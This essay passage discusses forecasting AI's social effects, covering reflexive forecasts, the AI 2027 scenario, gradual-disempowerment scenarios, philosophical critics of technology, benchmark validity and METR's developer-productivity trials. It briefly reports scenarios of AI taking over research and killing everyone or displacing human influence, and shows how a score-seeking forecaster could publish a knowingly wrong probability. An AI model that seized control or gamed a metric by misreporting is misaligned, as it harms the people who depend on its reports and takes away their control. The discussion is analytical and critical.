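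Estimates of social effects go wrong when they leave out things that nobody can list yet. Erdil cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who forecast in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and that automation would be worth paying for in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. If costs on these tasks fall by about 15%, productivity on them rises by about 17.6%. Multiplying that by 4.6% gives about 0.8%, close to the published figure.

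Erdil thinks this is a reasonable forecast for a better version of the AI models of 2024. But over ten years he expects AI to learn many tasks that it can't do at all now, and the 20% doesn't include those. He still trusts trends for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, which fits the good record of simple trend formulas. For other tasks, he would start from how hard they are and use the human brain as evidence of how much computing power and data would be enough to do them.

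Some surprising outcomes can be foreseen. Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, discusses a model by the economist Thomas Schelling in which two types of household live on a grid. Each household minds only if, say, more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type, yet the households repeatedly sort themselves into separate neighbourhoods. Nobody can deduce this pattern directly from the rule, but a computer can simulate it before a real neighbourhood has changed. Lohse also rejects three general arguments that social events are unpredictable in principle, including one from chaos theory. A rough forecast with a probability attached is still a prediction, and nobody expects social scientists to say exactly what an organisation will do on a particular day.

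The committee can reasonably forecast how many hours pupils will spend with AI, what it will cost, and whether it will pass a test that someone can already describe. It can also forecast how the number of teachers would change under slow or rapid AI progress. It is much less likely to predict which new jobs, institutions or grievances will matter most in 2036, because some of them don't have names yet.

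The committee's own forecast, that most pupils will learn mainly from AI tutors, falls in between. Someone could check it in ten years by counting pupils, but only if "AI tutor" still refers to something recognisable. A careful committee would also give a probability that the question will no longer make sense by then.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Marx's predictions also became one of the causes of later events. Jedlička (2026) points out in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Marxist movements tried to make the predictions come true, while Marx's opponents organised against them. Popper called this influence of predictions on events the Oedipus effect, after the king whose father abandoned him because of a prophecy, and who killed his father as a result.

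A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance of the event. Let p be the published probability, and let f(p) be the true chance of the event once people have read the forecast. The forecast is accurate if p = f(p).

Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance, p, that a cyberattack will close a large hospital this winter. A higher figure leads more hospitals to fix their software, so the true chance is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If the forecaster publishes 80%, the true chance is 32%. If the forecaster publishes 32%, fewer hospitals fix their software and the true chance is 61%. The forecast is accurate only when p = 0.8 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5. A forecaster who kept correcting the figure would publish 80%, 32%, 61%, 44%, 54%, 48% and so on, getting closer to 50%.

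Now suppose the forecast is about whether most schools will choose the same AI tutor. Schools don't want to end up with a product that nobody else uses, so each is more likely to buy the tutor if it expects the others to. Let f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. Setting f(p) = p gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the solutions are 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Published forecast | True chance of the hospital closure | True chance of the common tutor |
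|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 20% | 68% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% | 89.6% |
| 100% | 20% | 100% |

Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% for the common tutor would all be accurate, but the 50% forecast is unstable. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the true chance becomes 65%, and each correction moves the figure closer to 100%. If the forecaster starts at 40%, the corrections lead to zero. The forecaster can't use accuracy to choose among the three accurate figures, and so has to decide whether a common tutor would be a good thing or else let the result depend on whichever figure is published first.

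Two papers published in 1954 showed that a public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered a price forecast that producers read before deciding how much to supply. Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, considered an election forecast that people read before voting. In both cases, at least one accurate public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and people's reaction is continuous, so that a tiny change in the published figure never makes the outcome jump.

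For a probability, the reason can be seen on a graph of f. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, where f(p) = p, because f(0) can't be less than 0. It ends on or below the diagonal because f(1) can't be more than 1. A curve without breaks must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

Real reactions to a forecast can change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a law bans a product as soon as the published chance of a disaster reaches 50%, and the ban cuts the true chance from 90% to 10%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low and any forecast of 50% or more is too high, so no accurate forecast exists. Even when an accurate forecast does exist, finding it requires a good understanding of how people will respond to each possible figure, which forecasters rarely have for anything as large as the effect of AI on society.

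### Stable and optimal predictions

Automated predictions raise the same problem. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two standards for such predictions. A prediction is stable if it is the best one for the world that results from using it, so the results give no reason to change it. It is optimal if no other prediction would score better, when each is scored on the world that results from using it. For a single probability and a Brier score, the stable predictions are the solutions of p = f(p), where f(p) is the probability of the event when the prediction is p.

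The forecast with the best expected score need not be accurate. Suppose f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. The stable forecast is one third, and its expected Brier score is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22. If the forecaster publishes 0% instead, the true chance falls to 20% and the expected score is 0.20, the best possible, even though the forecaster knows the published figure is wrong. An honest forecast is guaranteed to get the best expected Brier score only when the forecast can't affect the event. In the example of the school tutor, all three solutions are stable, but 0% and 100% have a perfect expected score of 0 while 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who cared only about the score would push the schools towards 0% or 100%.

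Perdomo and colleagues also proved that repeated correction leads to a stable prediction if the world reacts weakly enough to the forecast. With a Brier score, this means that raising the forecast by one percentage point must change the true chance by less than one point. The change is 0.6 of a point in the hospital example, but 1.5 points in the tutor example when the forecast is near 50%, which is why corrections lead away from that solution.

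### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research. In one of its two endings, people go on to settle the solar system, and in the other, AI kills everyone.

Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, argued online that trying to predict AI accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". Huang discussed the criticism with Reboot podcast host Jessica in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Huang complained that the story makes its future look inevitable, partly because its authors advertise their forecasting records, and gives readers little idea how they could change that future. One of Huang's friends, who works in AI safety, found the story depressing and discouraging.

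Huang and Jessica also described how predictions can become causes. Investors fund a product because everyone is excited about it, and the product then wins the market because of that funding. Governments that expect a rival to escalate interpret whatever the rival does as escalation and respond in kind. Predictions about the next pope, by contrast, had no effect on the result.

Huang reports Kokotajlo's reply to the post. Kokotajlo said that he and his co-authors did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted that they would have that much influence. They planned to publish policy recommendations and a more hopeful vision later, because people would understand these better once they knew where things were heading by default. They also thought that a broad public conversation was better than persuading a few powerful people to use their influence privately. Huang found this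 sensible but suspected that Kokotajlo underrated his own influence. The following month J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper, which suggests that Huang's suspicion was reasonable.

The scenario's influence could make the future it describes more or less likely. It may help bring that future about if officials conclude that they must win a race with China. But officials might instead restrict dangerous research, in which case the scenario would help prevent what it describes, like the hospital warning. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so neither side can claim that the evidence supports it.

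A story may also convey more confidence than its authors have. If each of ten events has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten happening is about 11%. The authors said they weren't committed to the details, but a reader who remembers a vivid plot may think it much more likely than that, and people react to their own estimates. Huang also found it hard to tell which claims the authors endorsed. Jessica expected that if an event in the story didn't happen on time, defenders would say the general trend was still right.

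Huang would have preferred the authors to wait and publish the recommendations together with the scenario. Jessica suggested matching each turning point with something a government or company could do about it. That would help readers whether the forecast tends to be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, but it may also make them suspect that the authors chose the forecast to support the recommendations.

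### What gradual scenarios leave out

Other writers expect AI to cause damage slowly. In a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption build up until society collapses. Also in 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI becomes better than humans at running them.

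Jedlička argues that both scenarios are unlikely to unfold as written, because they treat people almost as onlookers. The feedback loops in the scenarios only make things worse. In a real society, people who lose their jobs or their say in decisions interpret what is happening to them, find allies and fight back. In 2023, for example, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and demanded rules to protect their work. Others become attached to AI, or depend on it for a living, and would probably defend it.

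Institutions matter as well, and chance events can determine how they develop for a long time. Before the Civil War, the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges, and the Union's victory helped to make one of them the standard. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in America, Europe and China because they have very different laws and institutions. He therefore thinks scenarios should branch more often than these two do.

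Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden social break caused by people's expectation of very powerful AI, whether or not the AI arrives. This extends the idea of a reflexive forecast well beyond the effects of a single published number. If enough people expect AI to replace them within five years, they may change their careers, their votes or their willingness to obey the law well before AI can replace them, and a forecaster who watches only benchmarks would miss these changes.

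Jedlička convincingly lists what the scenarios leave out, but he doesn't establish that they are improbable. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong resistance would have to be to overcome those forces, and the rebels didn't succeed in all of his examples. The Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to stop the spread of mechanised textile work, but the mill owners kept installing power looms.

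## How technology shapes the concepts and measures people reason with

The committee can forecast hours, costs and test scores more easily than new institutions or grievances, so its members could come to think of education mostly in terms of hours, costs and test scores. Several twentieth-century thinkers believed that technology had already changed modern thought as a whole in a similar way. A psychologist later described a smaller effect of this kind that is much easier to check.

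### Four critics of technological thinking

The German philosopher Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology*, accepted that technology is a means to human ends, but he thought it was also a way of seeing the world. He contrasted an old wooden bridge, which joins the banks of the Rhine and leaves it a river, with a hydroelectric plant, which makes the Rhine a supplier of water pressure. Even the view becomes a product that the holiday industry supplies to tourists. He called things that people treat as stock on call "standing-reserve", and the outlook behind this "enframing". People risk being treated as stock too, as when managers talk about human resources. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) adds the example of workers who take a holiday to recharge their batteries so that they return more productive.

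Heidegger accepted that calculation can give correct results, but he saw a danger that its success might lead people to derive all their standards from what they can order and calculate. For example, a committee might correctly forecast how many hours of teaching AI can supply without noticing that it had begun to think of teaching as a quantity to be supplied.

The historical dates seem to count against Heidegger. Modern physics, which treated nature as something to calculate, began in the seventeenth century, more than a hundred years before machine-powered technology. Heidegger accepted these dates but argued that the essence of modern technology was already at work, hidden, in physics. If enframing can operate before the machines exist, it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. He also wrote that enframing drives out every other way of seeing. Yet he expected his readers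 to feel the difference between the dammed Rhine and the Rhine of a poem by Hölderlin, which suggests that they could still see the river in another way.

In *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Ellul wrote about "technique", his term for all the methods, in any field, that people have rationally worked out to be the most efficient. Once somebody has shown which method is most efficient, any other choice looks irrational, so efficiency becomes the standard in schools and courts as well as factories. This also makes technology hard to control. John Wilkinson, the book's translator, asked how anyone could be sure that a massive effort to control technology would not be just another technical scheme.

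Ellul denied that he was a strict determinist and invited readers to show that his facts were wrong. His claim is about whole societies, so a counterexample would be a society that knows of a more efficient method and keeps refusing it, not one person who refuses to own a phone. Many countries still use juries, for example, although a judge sitting alone would be quicker and cheaper. A follower of Ellul could answer that juries are an efficient way to win public trust. But if any reason can count as efficiency, nothing could count against the claim.

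Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher, made a political version of this argument in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). He thought an industrial society that keeps people comfortable makes its arrangements look like common sense and criticism of them look unreasonable. One of his examples comes from interviews at the Hawthorne Works, an American factory. A worker complained that the pay rates for his job were too low. The researchers looked for a more specific meaning and found that his wife was in hospital and he was worried about the doctor's bills. The restated complaint was more precise, and a manager could deal with it one worker at a time, but it no longer concerned pay rates, a complaint other workers might have shared.

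The researchers may have understood that worker correctly, so the example shows that a restatement can narrow a question, but not that it leads to a wrong answer. Marcuse's larger claim would be weakened if comfortable societies produced mass movements that rejected their basic arrangements. Within four years of the book's publication, students in several rich countries were doing that, and some of them were quoting Marcuse. He had allowed for this possibility, writing that he wavered between thinking that such societies could hold back radical change and thinking that some forces might break through.

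Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, applied similar worries to computers in 1976. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, SSRC's summary of his book of the same name, explains how he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is a calculation, so somebody could eventually program it. Choosing takes judgement, which includes emotions and other non-mathematical factors. Weizenbaum thought AI might be possible, but that people should never let it make important decisions because it would always lack compassion and wisdom. He also objected that nobody fully understands a large AI program. The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn’t do* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, where a person can know how it works and still not know why it made a particular move.

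The objection that AI can't fully explain its decisions needs evidence that AI is worse at this than human judges, who can't fully explain theirs either. Weizenbaum's claim about compassion and wisdom can also be partly tested. It would look much weaker if people who didn't know the source consistently found an AI model's decisions wiser and kinder than a judge's. No such experiment could refute his moral view that a machine should not judge people, however well it does so.

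Weizenbaum's best example doesn't involve computers. According to the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, some scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam didn't think a moral objection was enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as an alternative. They had replaced the question of whether to attack these people with that of how best to do it.

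### From laboratory tools to theories of the mind

Gigerenzer (1991) argued in *From Tools to Theories* that psychologists draw new theories from the tools they use every day, and that colleagues who also use those tools accept the theories more readily.

One of his cases is about how people detect a faint sound. From the 1830s, psychologists explained this with a threshold. They held that a person hears a tone only if its effect on the nervous system is strong enough.

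Meanwhile the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out a method for choosing between two hypotheses. A researcher using it can accept a false hypothesis or reject a true one, and sets a cut-off by weighing how serious each mistake would be. Experimental psychologists took little interest in statistical tests before 1940, but by 1955 more than 80% of the experimental articles in leading journals used them.

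In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets proposed that the mind works like a statistician of this school. The senses always contain some noise. When a person listens for a tone, the mind compares how likely the sensation would be if there were a tone and if there were only noise, and the person answers "yes" if the ratio passes a cut-off. The cut-off depends on how much it matters to avoid a false alarm (hearing a tone that isn't there) or a miss. Experimenters then began to record both kinds of error, which had been uncommon. Tanner and Swets admitted that their theory seemed inconsistent with much of the existing data and criticised the form of those data, so new data can't have suggested the theory to them.

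The new theory of signal detection let experimenters find things they would otherwise have missed. Suppose Anna reports a tone on 90% of the trials that contain one and on 40% of the silent trials, while Ben reports one on 60% and 10%. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the rate of correct reports, F is the rate of false alarms, and z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Anna and Ben hear equally well by this measure, since d′ is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 for Anna and 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 for Ben. Anna detects more of the tones because she is readier to say yes, so the trials with tones would, on their own, wrongly suggest that she has better hearing.

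If Gigerenzer is right, we would expect psychologists to have ignored theories of the mind as a statistician until they were used to statistics themselves. He found two cases that test this. In 1927 Louis Thurstone published a model with almost the same mathematics as such theories, but neither he nor his followers thought of the mind as a statistician. Egon Brunswik did propose that idea in the 1940s, but he used correlations, the favourite tool of a rival group of psychologists, and experimental psychologists rejected it. Two cases are thin evidence, and Brunswik took several years to explain his idea clearly, which probably contributed to its rejection.

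A theory can also inherit questionable assumptions from the way people use a tool. Psychology textbooks taught statistics as if every problem had one correct answer, and Gigerenzer thinks researchers studying human error adopted this assumption. In a well-known problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. Tversky and Kahneman calculated the chance that it was blue as (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or 41%. The median answer people gave was 80%, which Tversky and Kahneman treated as an error. But 80% is correct for somebody who starts by treating the two colours as equally likely, which is defensible if the mix of cabs in the city is a poor guide to which company's drivers have accidents.

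After statistics, computers also changed how psychologists thought about the mind. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, describe how Simon learned to program an IBM computer in the summer of 1954 and later that summer began to think of both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. Few psychologists agreed until they had their own computers. In the mid-1960s, a Harvard research centre that should have welcomed the idea used its computer for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Acceptance spread after personal computers arrived in the late 1970s.

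Simon agreed with much of this but thought it one-sided, because only people who were already wondering how humans process information could have seen the computer that way. Familiarity may not fully explain the later acceptance, because cheap computers also made it much easier to test the theory with simulations.

### Counting thought in operations

If thinking is computation, forecasters can ask how much computation it takes. Erdil recommends using the human brain to estimate this for tasks that AI can't yet do. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain, given the right software, though the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the brain's computation that year to forecast when somebody could afford to train transformative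 AI.

Cotra had to decide what in biology corresponds to training a model. A person aged about thirty has lived for a billion (10⁹) seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second has done 10²⁴ in total. But a baby's brain is the product of evolution, and Cotra put the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history at around 10⁴¹ operations, which is 10¹⁷ times larger. If the computation that developers can afford grew tenfold every three years, they would reach the second figure 51 years after the first. Treating thought as computation therefore does not settle the date, which also depends on what the forecaster counts as training.

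Events can still prove such a forecast wrong. In 2022 Google trained its PaLM model with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the figure for one lifetime, and PaLM did not transform society. That counts against the simplest version of the estimate, to which Cotra had given little weight. These sums can help the committee estimate when a capability will arrive, but not what schools would do with it.

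### How a social question becomes a score

Forecasters also need to specify what they are forecasting. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out in *Unsocial Intelligence* that such definitions contain choices about what matters, even when they look technical. For example, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in 2005 that would measure progress by the share of human jobs machines can do acceptably. Helping a child with homework isn't a job in this sense when a parent does it, so a machine that could do it just as well would not raise the score.

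Suppose the committee asks how AI will change teaching. Nilsson's test narrows the question to whether AI can do a teacher's job acceptably, which leaves out whether schools would want it to and how the job might change. A whole job is hard to score, so somebody divides it into tasks and keeps the ones that examiners can mark, such as explaining fractions and correcting essays. Say these take 20 hours of a teacher's 50-hour week. An AI model scores 90% on them, and a newspaper reports that AI can do 90% of teaching. Measured by hours, the figure is 0.9 × 20/50, or 36%. Even that assumes the teacher could do the other 30 hours just as well without the first 20, but a teacher who never reads the essays may be slower to notice that a child is in trouble.

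All of these steps make the question easier to answer, so careful people have good reasons to take them. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) describes how researchers may then treat a high score as evidence of an ability, while developers work on whatever raises the score. In time, people may come to define the ability as whatever the benchmark measures. This differs from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. Under Goodhart's law the target stays the same, so people can still notice the gap between it and the measure. In the evaluation trap they no longer see a gap, because they have redefined the target to fit the measure. The psychologist Edwin Boring had a similar problem in mind in 1923 when he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test.

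Kalaitzidis proposes a four-step check. The assessor first states the ability, which for an AI tutor might be teaching fractions, and then identifies the theory behind the claim, perhaps that pupils learn when they get a clear explanation and then practise. From this the assessor works out what the tutor would have to do, such as get pupils to solve problems themselves. Finally, the assessor asks whether a system that didn't do this could still pass the benchmark. It could if examiners graded only explanations. A chatbot that wrote a clear solution to every homework problem would score very well while its pupils learned almost nothing. A test a month later, without the chatbot, would show how little they had learned.

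Kalaitzidis works through only one real case, a proposal for AI that learns on its own, and doesn't measure how far any concept has shifted. He accepts that his method should be dropped if ordinary benchmarks predict performance in new conditions just as well. In mathematics, benchmarks have been a better guide than his argument would lead us to expect. AI models' scores on competition problems rose for years, and then AI began to help mathematicians prove new results, which is very different from solving problems with known answers. His check also tests for the right internal mechanism, which matters less to the committee, because if pupils do learn more from an AI tutor, how the tutor works makes little difference.

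### Why a shaped concept can still be accurate

People have always reasoned with tools, and have often reasoned better because of them. Writing lets a person check an argument that is too long to hold in memory. Without the concept of probability, the committee could not state how confident it was or learn from a Brier score.

Gigerenzer doesn't think a theory is bad because it began as a tool, and one of his own examples led to a very successful theory. Astronomers used the bell curve to deal with errors in their observations of a star. In the nineteenth century Adolphe Quetelet, a former astronomer, applied it to society. He replaced the star's true position with the "average man" and treated real people's differences from that average as errors. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann then reasoned that gas molecules might resemble Quetelet's people, unpredictable individually but regular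 in large numbers. This helped them develop statistical mechanics, one of the great successes of physics. Quetelet's view of society, in which everyone who differs from the average is a mistake, is much harder to defend.

Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011), in *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?*, likewise argue that a theory's origin neither proves nor refutes it. They worry more about a circle in which a tool suggests a theory and then produces the only data that scientists use to support it. Independent evidence is one way to break this circle. For example, scientists came to believe in atoms partly because substances combine in fixed proportions, and partly because work on the structure of solids and the number of particles in a substance supported the same conclusion.

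The committee therefore can't tell whether a concept is sound from its origin alone, but it can ask whether its chosen measures could ever show evidence against its forecast. An experimenter who counted only correct reports would never have discovered that Anna was just more willing to say yes. Similarly, if the committee measures learning by the marks pupils get with an AI tutor's help, those marks will probably rise whether or not the pupils learn anything, and the forecast that pupils will be better off would look right either way.

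An exam taken without the AI tutor could show that the forecast was wrong. So could asking teachers an open question every year about what has got worse, because some of the problems of 2036 don't have names yet and no score can include them. The committee should also write down now which results would make it withdraw the forecast. By 2036, members who never work without AI may see no point in an exam without it. They may be right, but they should have to justify dropping it.

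## How using AI changes people's estimates of what it does

Most people who use AI at work, like the teacher on the committee who spent a year marking essays with it, have a view about how many hours it saves, but hardly any have timed their work to check. Software developers are the main exception. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, timed a group of them with and without AI and asked them how much difference they thought it had made. METR knows of no other study that has done both.

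### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers, run between February and June 2025. The developers worked on large open-source projects and had an average of five years' experience on their own project. Each listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The trial then randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for almost all of the 246 tasks.

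AI can lead people to write longer programs or split one job into several, so a study that counts lines of code or finished jobs may show a productivity gain that isn't there. Becker and colleagues avoided this by having developers describe each task before it was randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

| | Change in time per task when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
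| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured change | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured change runs from +2% to +39%. The true slowdown could therefore have been very small, but a 20% saving fits the data poorly.

These developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they weren't bad at estimating time in general. They also had the figures they needed to correct themselves, because the researchers calculated the slowdown from hours the developers had reported.

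Nobody knew how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Going by the trial's averages, a job that took two hours with AI would have taken about 101 minutes without it (120/1.19). A developer who believed AI saved 20% would have guessed 150 minutes (120/0.8). Experience corrects this mistaken estimate of the time without AI slowly. Each developer did about 15 tasks of very different lengths, and few people would notice a difference of one fifth among those without doing the statistics.

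### Less effort or less time

Developers could ignore AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, so being allowed to use it shouldn't have slowed down anyone who judged it correctly and wanted to finish quickly. Becker and colleagues concluded that over-optimism probably contributed to the slowdown, since people who think a tool is saving them time will keep using it even when it isn't.

The developers may also have cared about something other than speed. One said that working with AI took less effort, and another said they hadn't really thought about some of the problems, though a third noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor, the AI code editor METR had provided. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, checking the AI's output, and doing nothing visible.

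People might naturally remember an easy two hours as shorter than a hard two hours, but the trial didn't test this. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, about the gap between belief and measurement, and Rush replied that the study doesn't fully explain it. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people to rate the effort of each task, then checking whether they underestimate the time most on the tasks that felt easiest.

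If the explanation is right, the developers noticed a real benefit but misidentified it. The teacher could make the same mistake. Less tiring marking is worth having, but a committee that recorded it as hours saved might forecast that schools will need fewer teachers.

### The disappearing comparison group

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 because AI tools had improved and many developers now used agents, which carry out a whole task by themselves. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% for those ten (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the 47 new developers (interval −15% to +9%), and both intervals include zero.

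METR doesn't trust these figures. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment in case they had to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

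A study can miss a large gain from AI if developers withhold the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight would each take 5 hours by hand and 4.8 hours with AI. The other two would each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI, the figures one participant gave for the kind of task they avoided submitting. The developer submits only the first eight.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saving |
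|---|---|---|---|
| Eight submitted | 40 | 38.4 | 4% |
| Two withheld | 40 | 4 | 90% |
| All ten | 80 | 42.4 | 47% |

The coin flip is fair for the eight tasks it covers, and the experiment correctly measures a 4% saving on them. But AI has nearly halved the developer's total working time.

Nobody knows whether the real hidden gain is close to that large. METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks are missing. The "20 hours by hand" figure is a guess about how long the work would have taken, since nobody did it by hand, and developers in the first trial got this kind of estimate wrong.

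Developers' guesses about how much time AI saves them contain some information. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), found a 6% time saving overall. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD also made a deliberately generous estimate, which assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing from the data and that AI helped those about as much as it helped the best cases observed. The estimated saving was still only about 20%.

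The comparison can also overstate how much AI helps. Becker and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers who rely on AI may lose some of their skill at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. A participant in the second experiment compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers who are used to AI may also misremember how long tasks took without it, although METR didn't test anyone's memory.

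METR has proposed several ways round the problem:

- Short experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept either condition.
- Giving everyone the same fixed task would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit.
- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also stop that, but even fewer people would agree to take part.
- Surveys and records of ordinary work need nobody to give up AI, but they don't show what would have happened without it.

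In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone used AI, the pilot can show how much better one model is than the other, but not how much either helps compared with working without AI.

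Studies of AI tutors in schools could lose their comparison group in the same way. To find out in 2036 whether the tutors help, researchers will need similar pupils who don't have them, and parents who believe in the tutors may not agree to let their children go without.

### Speed and value

If few people will work without AI, researchers can still ask workers what they think it does. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median answers to three differently worded questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

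AI can increase people's speed more than the value of their work, because it changes which tasks they take on. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, that week's output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the researcher seems to be 3.9 times as fast. But nobody would have built the website without AI, and perhaps nobody needed it. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that a person does only because AI has made it quick.

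METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives a fuller calculation for an engineer who works eight hours a day on documents and pieces of code. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a piece of code takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The value of a day's work is √(documents × pieces of code), so a lot of one can't fully make up for a lack of the other, and the engineer does best to spend four hours on each.

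Without AI, the day yields 4 documents and 0.8 of a piece of code, with a value of √3.2, or about 1.8. With AI it yields 4 of each, with a value of 4. There are now three defensible answers to how much AI helped:

| Question | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could the engineer do the old day's work? | 8 ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.7 times |
| How much more valuable is the day's work? | 4 ÷ 1.8 | 2.2 times |
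| How much longer would the new day's work take by hand? | 24 ÷ 8 hours | 3 times |

For people who plan their time well, the gain in value always falls between the results of the first and third calculations. The first leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI does quickly. The third counts that work as if it had been worth the time it would have taken without AI. Someone looking back over a week with AI will most easily think of the third, because they remember the work they did that week.

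METR also asked how AI's effect had changed over time. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what the developers in the first trial believed at the time, since a 20% time saving makes a person 1.25 times as fast. Those were different people in different jobs, and some of the survey's respondents may really have gained that much. But there is no sign that another year of experience led people to think they had been too optimistic in 2025.

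METR found other reasons to doubt the survey results. Seven respondents answered 10 times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have remembered the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates towards the truth, or given that single result too much weight and corrected too far. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where it helps more. METR weakly favours the first explanation, which is also the most flattering to METR. Timing its staff and some other respondents on similar work could help settle this, but would again require people to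 work without AI.

### What carries over to other jobs

The 2025 trial tested AI where it was likely to help least. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions that the AI didn't know. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that beginners, or people starting a new project, might well have become faster. They also expected better AI to speed up the same developers on the same work, and METR now thinks it likely that AI helps developers more than it did in early 2025. The 19% slowdown is out of date as a description of AI, but it is still useful evidence that people can use a tool for weeks and be wrong about whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

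Nobody has shown that teachers or nurses make the same mistake. Some jobs give clearer feedback than programming does. A translator paid by the page, for example, would soon notice a slowdown because their income would fall.

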